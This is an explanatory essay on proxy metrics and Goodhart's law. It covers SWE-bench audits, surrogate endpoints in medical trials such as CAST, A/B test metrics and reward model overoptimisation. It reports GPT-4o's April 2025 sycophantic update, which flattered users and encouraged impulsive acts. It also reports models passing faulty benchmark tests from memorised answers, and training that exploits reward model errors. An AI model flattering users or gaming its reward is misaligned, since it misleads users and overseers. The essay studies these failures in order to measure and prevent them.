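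Kearns (2025), one of the reviewers, has since tried to calculate convergent and discriminant validity in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The paper uses the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks, such as logical deduction and detecting sarcasm. It treats each result as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, plus an error specific to the task. If two tasks measure the same ability, that ability should have a large weight in both and a smaller weight in unrelated tasks.

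Larger models tend to do better at everything. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for size. In a standard statistical model, one dominant ability accounted for 72% of the shared variation and partly tracked model size. Kearns's own model, which includes size and assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve, produced three main abilities, and Kearns concludes that the single general ability was a proxy for size. However, a version with the S-shaped curve but without size produced almost the same three abilities, which weakens the evidence for that conclusion. Kearns's model also predicted results on unseen tasks with a lower average error than a rival method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

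None of the 19 tasks involved repairing software, so the thesis can't show what SWE-bench Verified measures. It does give a reason to be careful with convergent evidence, since two programming benchmarks may rank models alike only because bigger models do better on both.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove bad tasks from an earlier benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 original tasks, and the company kept 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, was confident that only 5% to 10% of the 500 were flawed. But in the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

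OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests would fail any patch that lacked a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One such task came from a change that fixed three problems, but its description covered only one of them. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

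The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500, and the true figure is higher if any of the other 362 are faulty too. Even 16% is well above Epoch AI's estimate, and Epoch AI's current page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, carries the rating "Flawed". The audit looked at tasks that a model often fails, which is an efficient way to find tests that reject good code but a poor way to find tests that accept bad code, because models tend to pass those.

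OpenAI also found contamination. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to see what they remembered of each task. Each could reproduce either the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. Contamination can also help a model pass faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from a later release of the software.

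OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and on which it had found less contamination. It audited the tasks in SWE-bench Pro only afterwards, and it withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of all 731. In a parallel review, five engineers examined each flagged task, which gave a count of 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

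Models can pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, but if 27.4% of the tasks were broken, only 72.6% were sound, so the leading model must have passed some broken ones. One reason is that some tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes. The engineers reported this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in only 4.1%. Faults can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, and there is no simple way to correct its total score.

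OpenAI audited benchmarks on which it reports its own results. It chose the selection rules, the definition of a fault and the reviewers, and in the second audit it also supplied the AI agents. A company whose models are improving only slowly on a test has a motive to find fault with the test. That doesn't make the findings wrong. Anyone can compare the published examples with the public code, and the evidence that GPT-5.2 had seen some answers was unflattering to OpenAI. But outside reviewers who examined a random sample, including tasks that models pass, would estimate the overall fault rate more reliably.

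### Would maintainers accept the code?

In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined whether code that passes a project's tests is good enough to use. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR staff then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and judged that none was ready to add to the project, though four had passed all the tests. METR estimated that those four needed an average of 26 more minutes of work each. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one got the core function wrong. The study was small, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

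A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), did use maintainers. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, without being told which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so the gold measure was itself noisy. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Before adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

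The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches ranged from poor style to breaking other code or failing to fix the problem. Some of these faults would be easy to fix. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work. METR does not claim that the models are incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, so the gap may be different for current models. There was weak evidence that the gap was growing over time, but it depended on which models METR included.

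METR still thinks benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but its own data support only coarse comparisons. Of the study's 95 tasks, the oldest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed the tests on 30 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63. The newer model also did better with the maintainers. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 passed on 60 and 61, too close to 63 to rank the three models. Yet the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

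SWE-bench Verified can help distinguish a model that passes a third of the tasks from one that passes two-thirds, as long as contamination doesn't explain the difference. It can't reliably rank models that all score around 80%, because at least 16% of the tasks are faulty and the models may have memorised some of the answers.

It also can't justify merging patches without review. Before any adjustment for noise, the maintainers' acceptance rates were only a third to a half of the test pass rates. If a project merged every passing patch, its maintainers would have rejected at least half of them. Even a 95% acceptance rate wouldn't be enough if the other 5% included patches that corrupt users' files.

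### What agreement on ordinary cases leaves open

Even if the office follows the whole procedure and finds that its score ranks drafts well, including near the top, the agreement may depend on a feature that only tends to accompany quality, such as length. If this model's longer drafts are usually more complete, a score that rewards length will agree with the experts. Training on that score could then make the drafts longer without making them better.

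Marking another thousand ordinary drafts would narrow the interval around the agreement figure, but it would do little to show whether length or completeness raises the score if the two nearly always go together in those drafts. To find out, the office would have to lengthen some drafts without adding content and see whether their scores go up.

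## Checking that raising the proxy raises the objective

Lengthening drafts without adding content would test only one suspicion, and the office also needs to test the change it plans to make. If it is considering a new prompt because the resulting drafts score better, it could randomly assign incoming reports to the old or new prompt, then compare the experts' marks as well as the scores.

The new prompt might raise the average score by six points while the share of misleading summaries rises from 4% to 7%, and the higher-scoring drafts under either prompt could still be the better ones. This is possible because a correlation is measured across drafts that differ for many reasons, such as the clarity of the original report. A clear report tends to produce a summary that is both confident and accurate. Telling the model to sound confident changes the tone without making the summary more accurate.

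This is the causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, and medical researchers have studied it longest. Counting deaths can take years, so drug trials often use a *surrogate endpoint*, a marker such as blood pressure that stands in for an outcome such as survival. Even if the marker predicts survival very well in untreated patients, doctors still need to know whether a drug that improves the marker also helps patients live longer.

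### The CAST trial

Some heart attack survivors develop frequent extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. They are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect that these drugs would save lives. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) recounts that regulators had approved such drugs on the evidence that they reduced irregular heartbeats.

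The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats prevented deaths. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the patients had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. The investigators first tried 2,309 patients on encainide, flecainide or moricizine while recording their heartbeats, and 1,727 responded to one of the drugs. They randomly assigned only these patients to a drug or a placebo, so the main trial compared only patients whose marker a drug had already improved.

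After an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped giving both drugs in April 1989. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a registry entry, records that the investigators also stopped the moricizine part of the trial early, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

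According to an abstract of the later analysis, on the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* page, irregular heartbeats caused 43 deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The drugs had increased the kind of death they were supposed to prevent. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were equally common in both groups, so watching for milder harm would have given no warning. The investigators did not know how the drugs caused the extra deaths.

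A doctor treating one of these patients would have seen the patient's heart recording improve. Detecting the harm required counting deaths and comparing them with those in a comparison group, and Hsiao and Parast write that the mistake had by then killed thousands of people.

Surrogates have also served patients well. Hsiao and Parast give the example of imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved early because of its effect on blood counts and other markers. Longer studies later found that it extended survival. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, add the diabetes drug Jardiance, which was approved for lowering blood glucose and later found to reduce deaths from heart disease. Refusing to use any surrogate would have delayed both drugs.

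### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate paradox

In 1989, the year of CAST's first results, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for which surrogate markers are safe to use. The marker must be related to the outcome, and it must account for the whole effect of the treatment on the outcome. Once we know a patient's marker, also knowing their treatment should not help us predict the outcome. If *S* is the marker, *Y* the outcome and *G* the treatment group, this means *P*(*Y* | *S*, *G*) = *P*(*Y* | *S*).

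*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for reporting trials, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that they require evidence that the treatment has no effect on the outcome once the surrogate is accounted for. A trial may find no remaining effect because it enrolled too few patients to detect one.

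If a treatment also affects patients by some other route, it can improve the marker and still do harm. This is the *surrogate paradox*. The following numbers are invented, with 1,000 patients in each group:

| Marker | Untreated patients | Survivors | Treated patients | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 400 | 360 (90%) | 800 | 656 (82%) |
| Poor | 600 | 480 (80%) | 200 | 140 (70%) |
| All | 1,000 | 840 (84%) | 1,000 | 796 (79.6%) |

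The treatment doubles the number of patients with a good marker. Among both treated and untreated patients, those with a good marker survive more often than those with a poor one. Based only on the survival rates of untreated patients, we would expect 720 + 160 = 880 treated patients to survive. But 796 do, 44 fewer than without treatment.

Prentice's criterion fails here, because a patient with a good marker has a 90% chance of survival without the treatment and 82% with it. The table can't show why. Perhaps improving the marker saves lives, but the drug's side effects kill more people than the better marker saves. Or the marker may be only a symptom, like a fever, so that improving it saves nobody and there is no benefit to offset the side effects.

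Three conditions together rule out the paradox. In the table below, μ₁(*s*) is the average outcome of treated patients whose marker equals *s*, and μ₀(*s*) is the corresponding average for untreated patients. Higher values of the marker and the outcome are better.

| Condition | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | For every level *s*, at least as large a share of treated as of untreated patients have a marker above *s* | Holds: 80% against 40% have a good marker |
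| Monotonicity | μ₀(*s*) never falls as *s* rises | Holds: 90% against 80% survive |
| Non-negative residual effect | μ₁(*s*) is at least μ₀(*s*) at every *s* | Fails: 82% against 90%, and 70% against 80% |

If the residual effect is not negative, treated patients do at least as well as untreated patients with the same marker, so their average outcome is at least what we would predict by applying μ₀ to their markers. By dominance and monotonicity, this prediction is at least the average outcome without treatment. These conditions are therefore enough to give E[μ₁(*S*₁)] ≥ E[μ₀(*S*₁)] ≥ E[μ₀(*S*₀)], where *S*₁ and *S*₀ are the markers with and without treatment.

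A higher average marker would not be enough for the second step. A drug could raise the average by greatly improving the markers of fairly healthy patients while worsening those of the sickest, who have the most to lose.

Researchers can test all three conditions in a completed trial that recorded both the marker and the outcome, using the free CRAN package *SurrogateParadoxTest*. In a new trial that records only the marker, they can test only dominance, because monotonicity and the residual effect involve unmeasured outcomes. Hsiao, Tian and Parast point out that passing the tests in the old trial protects patients in the new one only if the relation between marker and outcome stays exactly the same, which they consider unlikely. Hsiao and Parast call the old trial's results on these conditions arguably irrelevant, since anyone with its outcome data can already see whether the treatment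 did harm.

Failing a test doesn't prove harm either. If 89% of the treated patients with a good marker survived, and 79% of those with a poor one, the residual effect would still be negative, but 870 treated patients would survive, 30 more than without treatment.

### Evidence from many past trials

A single trial shows what one treatment did. With many trials that recorded both the marker and the outcome, researchers can check whether treatments that improved the marker more also improved the outcome more. This relationship is called *trial-level surrogacy*. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a widely accepted ranking of evidence for a surrogate, from weakest to strongest: biological plausibility, a correlation between marker and outcome across individual patients, and a relation between treatment effects on the marker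 and on the outcome across randomised trials.

*A New Frequentist Implementation of the Daniels and Hughes Bivariate Meta‐Analysis Model* builds on a model in which each trial supplies two estimates, the treatment's effect on the marker and its effect on the outcome. Researchers can fit a line, outcome effect = α + β × marker effect, and see how far individual trials fall from it. The model also accounts for the correlation between the two estimates within each trial, which arises because both come from the same patients. Without this adjustment, a set of useless treatments could produce a convincing line, because a treated group that happens to include more healthy people will look better on both the marker and the outcome.

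The *surrogate threshold effect* turns the line into a rule for decisions. It is the smallest effect on the marker that predicts a real benefit in the outcome after allowing for uncertainty. Suppose past trials give α = −1 and β = 0.5, and that the outcome of a new trial should fall within 2 points of the line 95% of the time. A drug that raises the marker by 4 points has a predicted benefit of 1, but the range runs from −1 to 3, so it may do harm. The bottom of the range reaches zero only when the marker effect is 6, which is the threshold. (In practice the range gets wider for effects larger than any in the past trials.)

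The range has to be a *prediction interval*, which covers the result of one new trial, because a confidence interval covers only the average over trials. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a related measure, the gap between a treatment's effects on the marker and on the outcome. The half-width of its prediction interval is proportional to √(*s*² + τ²), where *s* is the standard error of the average gap and τ is how much the gap truly varies between trials. Adding trials shrinks *s* towards zero but does not reduce τ, so a surrogate with a large τ is unreliable for the next drug even if we know the average gap precisely.

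*Evaluating surrogates for overall survival in the adjuvant treatment of bladder cancer* gives thresholds for chemotherapy when the surrogate is disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. A new treatment would have to cut the rate of relapse or death by 34% to 54% (a hazard ratio of 0.66 to 0.46), depending on the size of the trial, before one could expect a significant gain in overall survival. The analysis also predicted each trial's result from the other trials, and every observed result fell inside its 95% prediction interval.

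That is encouraging, but wide intervals make the test easier to pass. For one Spanish trial, which was not used to fit the line, the predicted hazard ratio for death was 0.53, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.83. That interval runs from a cut in the death rate of about two-thirds to one of about a sixth. The observed ratio, 0.38, fell inside it.

Some surrogates have no useful threshold. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* considers a cancer drug with a risk of fatal side effects. If that risk is unrelated to how much the drug improves the surrogate, larger improvements still predict longer survival, and a large enough one may outweigh the risk. But if the risk grows in proportion to the benefit that comes through the surrogate, even a very large improvement may not help.

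Regulators and health services often rely on surrogates without this kind of evidence. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* reviewed 18 cancer appraisals by NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. The appraisals used 37 surrogate endpoints but quantified how only two of them related to the final outcome.

### Will the relation hold in a new study?

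Several recent methods try to estimate how misleading a surrogate could be in a study that measures only the surrogate. Hsiao, Tian and Parast use data from a single earlier study and ask how much the curve linking the surrogate to the outcome would have to change for the new treatment to be harmful. A conclusion based on the surrogate is fairly safe if only a drastic change would imply harm, but not if a slight change would.

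Hsiao and Parast extend this to several earlier studies, which show how much the curve really varies. Their method fits an average curve for treated and untreated patients, along with the typical deviation from it. It then draws several hundred plausible curves for the new study, applies them to the markers measured there, and calculates the treatment's effect on the outcome each time. The share of negative results estimates the probability of the surrogate paradox. (They call it the "resilience probability", although a high value is bad.)

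Hsiao and Parast tried the method on data from schizophrenia trials that compared the drugs risperidone and haloperidol, treating the patients of each of 28 psychiatrists as a separate study. The surrogate was an 18-item symptom scale and the outcome was a fuller 30-item scale. Among one psychiatrist's patients, risperidone did better than haloperidol on the short scale but worse on the long one, and the estimated probability of the paradox was 0.15. Among another's, risperidone did better on both scales, and the estimate was 0.02. Hsiao and Parast take this as support for the method, but the standard errors were 0.345 and 0.308, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The paradox itself may also have been due to chance, because some psychiatrists had as few as six patients in each treatment group.

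Their simulations are better evidence, and they also show how much the estimated probability of the paradox depends on the assumed shape of the curve. In one setting, the true probability was 0.078, and the average estimate was 0.082 with flexible curves and 0.838 with straight lines.

*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different gap in the data, which is that nobody observes the same patient both with and without a treatment. The data therefore fit many accounts of how individual patients respond. The paper's method judges a surrogate by the worst of the accounts that the analyst considers plausible. If the marker and the outcome might move in opposite directions, the surrogate's measured usefulness shrinks towards zero. Because the method is cautious, it may lose some predictive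 power when the surrogate is sound.

The method can also apply a surrogate to a different population, if patients with the same baseline characteristics would respond the same way in both. This assumption can fail if the study didn't record the characteristic that matters. *SurroPilot* (2026) cites evidence from cancer studies that a marker can be informative for patients as a whole but much less informative for those with a particular molecular type of tumour.

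### Choosing metrics for online experiments

Companies that run websites and apps have the same problem on a shorter timescale. They test changes with *A/B tests*, which assign users at random to the old version or the new one. The outcome a company wants, such as subscribers still paying a year later, is usually slow to appear. The field calls the measure of this outcome the *north star* metric. According to *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023), measuring it during a short test may not help, because it often barely moves and any early movement may reverse once the novelty wears off or users learn how the new version works.

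Teams therefore look for a short-term metric to use instead. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) draws directly on medicine, citing both Prentice's paper and the work on validating surrogates across trials. Large companies have an advantage over drug regulators because they may have run hundreds of comparable experiments. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses that history to find the weighted combination of short-term metrics that would best guide decisions about long-term results.

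Suppose a video service has the following record, with invented percentage changes:

| Past change | Minutes watched in week 1 | Users returning in week 4 | Renewals after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoplay | +5.0 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| More notifications | +3.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Faster loading | +2.0 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Better search | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.6 |

The two changes that increased viewing most were the ones that reduced renewals, so the service would have adopted them by mistake if it had relied on minutes watched. This can happen even if people who watch more are more likely to renew, as they may well be. The measure of users returning in week 4 moved in the same direction as renewals every time. A real analysis would need many more experiments, because effects this small are easily lost in noise.

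*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, separates surrogates based on observation from those based on experiments. The link between a person's viewing and their renewal is observational, whereas the comparison in the table uses experiments. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) proposes using past experiments to count how often each metric shows an effect that isn't there, misses a real one, or gets the direction wrong. Getting the direction wrong is the error closest to the surrogate paradox, and a team that checked only how often a metric gave a clear result could easily overlook it.

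A metric that gives clear results can still be a poor guide to the objective. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* found that the more sensitive a proxy was in the short term, the worse it was at detecting long-term movements in the north star. A team can't solve this problem by assuming that its chosen metrics capture every route to the long-term result. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) acknowledges that its own version of this assumption isn't testable in practice, and warns that too few surrogates can leave some routes out.

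### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. That signal is often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

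Before release, the automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the evaluation and A/B test results over the testers' impressions, and has since called this the wrong decision.

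By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned, among other changes, to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early.

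The A/B test may have been accurate about what it measured. Random assignment shows whether an update makes users happier with their answers during the test, but OpenAI wanted answers that were good for them. In a first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The measures in its A/B tests also included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If the update had learned to win approval by agreeing with people, it would have done well in the test.

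OpenAI also couldn't have established from past releases whether updates that pleased users in a short test served them well later, because it had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the previous year. In its account, OpenAI gives no figures and calls its explanation of the causes an early assessment, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs signal contributed. The account is still fairly strong evidence about the decision, because the company was admitting that it had overruled a warning.

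### When an intervention is new in kind

Suppose the office had a much better record than OpenAI's. It had revised its prompt 20 times, and whenever the quality score went up, the experts' marks went up too. This would be good evidence that a twenty-first revision that raises the score will also raise the marks, but much weaker evidence that training a model on the score will raise them, even if the score goes up by the same amount.

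One reason is that people wrote those revisions to improve the summaries, and the score rose because the summaries got better. Training reinforces any change that raises the score, whether or not it improves the summary. The model might learn to write more carefully, or it might learn to use a stock phrase that the reward model scores highly. None of the 20 revisions relied on that phrase, so they provide no evidence of how often it appears in bad summaries.

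More data of the same kind won't fix this. A prediction interval covers what Hughes and colleagues call "new, similar trials", and Hsiao and Parast's method bases its plausible curves on the variation among past studies. Neither calculation can account for an intervention that raises the score in a way no earlier one did. An analyst could widen the interval to be safe, but the past data don't show by how much.

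The office would therefore need to train a version of the model on the score and have experts mark its summaries alongside those from a version not trained on the score. CAST did the equivalent by counting deaths among patients whose heartbeats the drugs had already improved.

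## Measuring how much optimisation the proxy can bear

An experiment like that tests only one amount of training. Experts might find the summaries better after 1,000 updates and worse after 20,000, or like the best of four drafts and dislike the best of 10,000. To set a limit, the office needs to measure optimisation pressure and see how the experts' marks change as it increases.

### Best-of-n and KL divergence

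The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n*, generating *n* candidates and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Researchers usually express optimisation pressure as a *KL divergence*, which measures how far the optimised system's outputs have moved from the base policy's. It is the sum of π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over all outputs *y*, where π₀(*y*) is the probability that the base policy produces *y* and π(*y*) is the probability that the optimised system does. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the *nat*. If a system stops producing half of its usual outputs and produces each of the others twice as often, the ratio is 2 for every output it still produces, and the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats.

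Best-of-n has its own formula. Take a draft that scores higher than a share *u* of the drafts the base policy writes. It wins only if the other *n* − 1 drafts all score lower, which has probability *u*ⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n makes such a draft *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. With four drafts, the very best become four times as likely and a median one becomes half as likely (4 × 0.5³). Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winners gives

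KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

as long as no two drafts tie. That is 0.64 nats for the best of 4, 3.6 for the best of 100 and 8.2 for the best of 10,000. Once *n* is large, doubling the number of drafts adds only about 0.7 nats.

### Selection when the errors are normal

Suppose the drafts' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. The score then has variance 2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest of 100 scores averages 2.51 × √2, or 3.55. Value and error have the same variance, so on average each makes up half of the winning score.

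| Drafts | KL (nats) | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Average true value if the score had no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

This effect is purely regressional. If the variances differ, the value's share of the score is Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this for independent normal variables. The share never reaches zero, so in this example the office should keep generating drafts until the expected gain no longer justifies producing another.

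In the same case, the correlation between score and value falls from 0.71 across all drafts to about 0.30 among the top 1%. This is due to range restriction, since the top drafts vary much less in score. So a weak correlation among them doesn't by itself show that harder selection would do harm.

### When large errors are more common

Normally distributed errors are *light-tailed*: very large ones are extremely rare. A draft with a very high score is therefore likely to combine a good value with a moderately large error. The chance that a *heavy-tailed* error exceeds *x* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *x*.

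Suppose the values are still normally distributed, but the share of drafts with an error above *x* is 1/*x*³, for any *x* above 1. Then one draft in 1,000 has an error above 10, while fewer than one in 400 million has both a value and an error above 5. Nearly every draft that scores 10 or more is therefore an ordinary draft with a huge error, and a stricter threshold selects for bigger errors.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the proxy's error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of the selected drafts eventually falls back to the base policy's average as optimisation increases. They call this outcome catastrophic, although in their model it is no worse than not optimising.

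Kwa and colleagues also show that a small KL divergence offers no protection here. Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward during training, to keep the model close to the base policy. In the example above, a model could learn to write drafts with errors over 1,000 once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in a billion, and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats, a fiftieth of that of best-of-4. To get a similar rise from errors above 10, the model would have to produce them once in 10 attempts, which takes 0.37 nats. The more extreme the error, the less KL divergence it takes to exploit it, so a policy can reach any average score within any KL limit above zero. Training won't necessarily find such policies, and Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

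By contrast, if value and error are independent and light-tailed, and the value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the average value without bound.

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models. For the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, the scores of 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A model that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the chat model, farther than picking the best of a million drafts would move it, yet its average score would rise by only about 0.02 points. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed, though the experiment measured scores rather than errors, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

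El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask what happens to the correlation between score and value among the top-scoring options as selection gets stricter. They call the effect *weak* if the correlation goes to zero, so that further optimisation is useless, and *strong* if it turns negative, so that further optimisation is harmful. Their main cases, all with independent errors, are these:

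| True value | Error | Effect of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Correlation approaches zero very slowly, and value keeps rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Correlation reaches zero, and value stops rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Correlation turns negative, and value rises, then falls back |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Correlation approaches 1 |

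Even when the error is independent of value, score and value can be negatively correlated among the drafts that pass a threshold. In the earlier example, errors above *x* average 1.5*x*. Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is a score of 10. A worthless draft needs an error of at least 10 to pass, so the worthless drafts that pass have an average error of 15 and an average score of 15. A perfect draft needs an error of only 9, so the perfect drafts that pass have an average error of 13.5 and an average score of 14.5, which is lower than that of the worthless ones.

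El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when the errors have thick tails, selecting a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between score and value. That fraction is about half when ρ = 0.9 and 14% when ρ = 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the formula is not reliable as a general rule. In one of their own examples, where value and error both follow power laws, selection became counterproductive only at about one option in four million, far beyond the suggested limit.

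### Errors that depend on the draft

Kwa and colleagues' warning about small KL divergences holds even if a draft's error depends on its value. The other results assume that error and value are independent, which is convenient for proofs but implausible for a learned score. A reward model's errors have causes, such as a bias towards length or confident phrasing, and drafts that exploit those biases may be worse as a result. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems not to hold in practice.

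One of their counterexamples shows that weakening the assumption even slightly can overturn the reassuring result for light tails. The values are normal with variance 1. Drafts with values between −1 and 1 get a normal error with variance 4, and all other drafts are scored exactly. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every value, and the score looks better than one with this kind of error on every draft. Yet an ordinary draft is over a million times as likely to score 6 or more through error as a draft is to have a true value that high. Strong selection therefore picks almost only drafts with values between −1 and 1, so the average value can't rise past about 1. If the error had the same variance for all drafts, the average value would keep rising.

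El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case. The error again averages zero and has the same variance at every value, but its tail is thickest for the worst options. Selecting for a high score then lowers the average value without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) continues this work without the independence assumption.

The office therefore can't calculate a safe amount of optimisation from a correlation and the spread of the errors, even if it knows both exactly, so it has to optimise the proxy and check the results.

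### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

Having people judge every result is expensive, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a large reward model in their place. This *gold* model, with 6 billion parameters, scored both answers in each of 100,000 pairs and labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised answers against a proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and had the gold model score the results. The gold model cost little to run, so they could measure the whole curve of gold score against the amount of optimisation.

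The proxy score kept going up. The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fitted the average gain in gold score:

- for best-of-n, *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- for reinforcement learning, *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

α determines the early gains and β the later losses. Both depend on the method and the reward model, so best-of-n and reinforcement learning have different values of α. The second formula can't be right very close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives tested extrapolated less well or needed an extra parameter.

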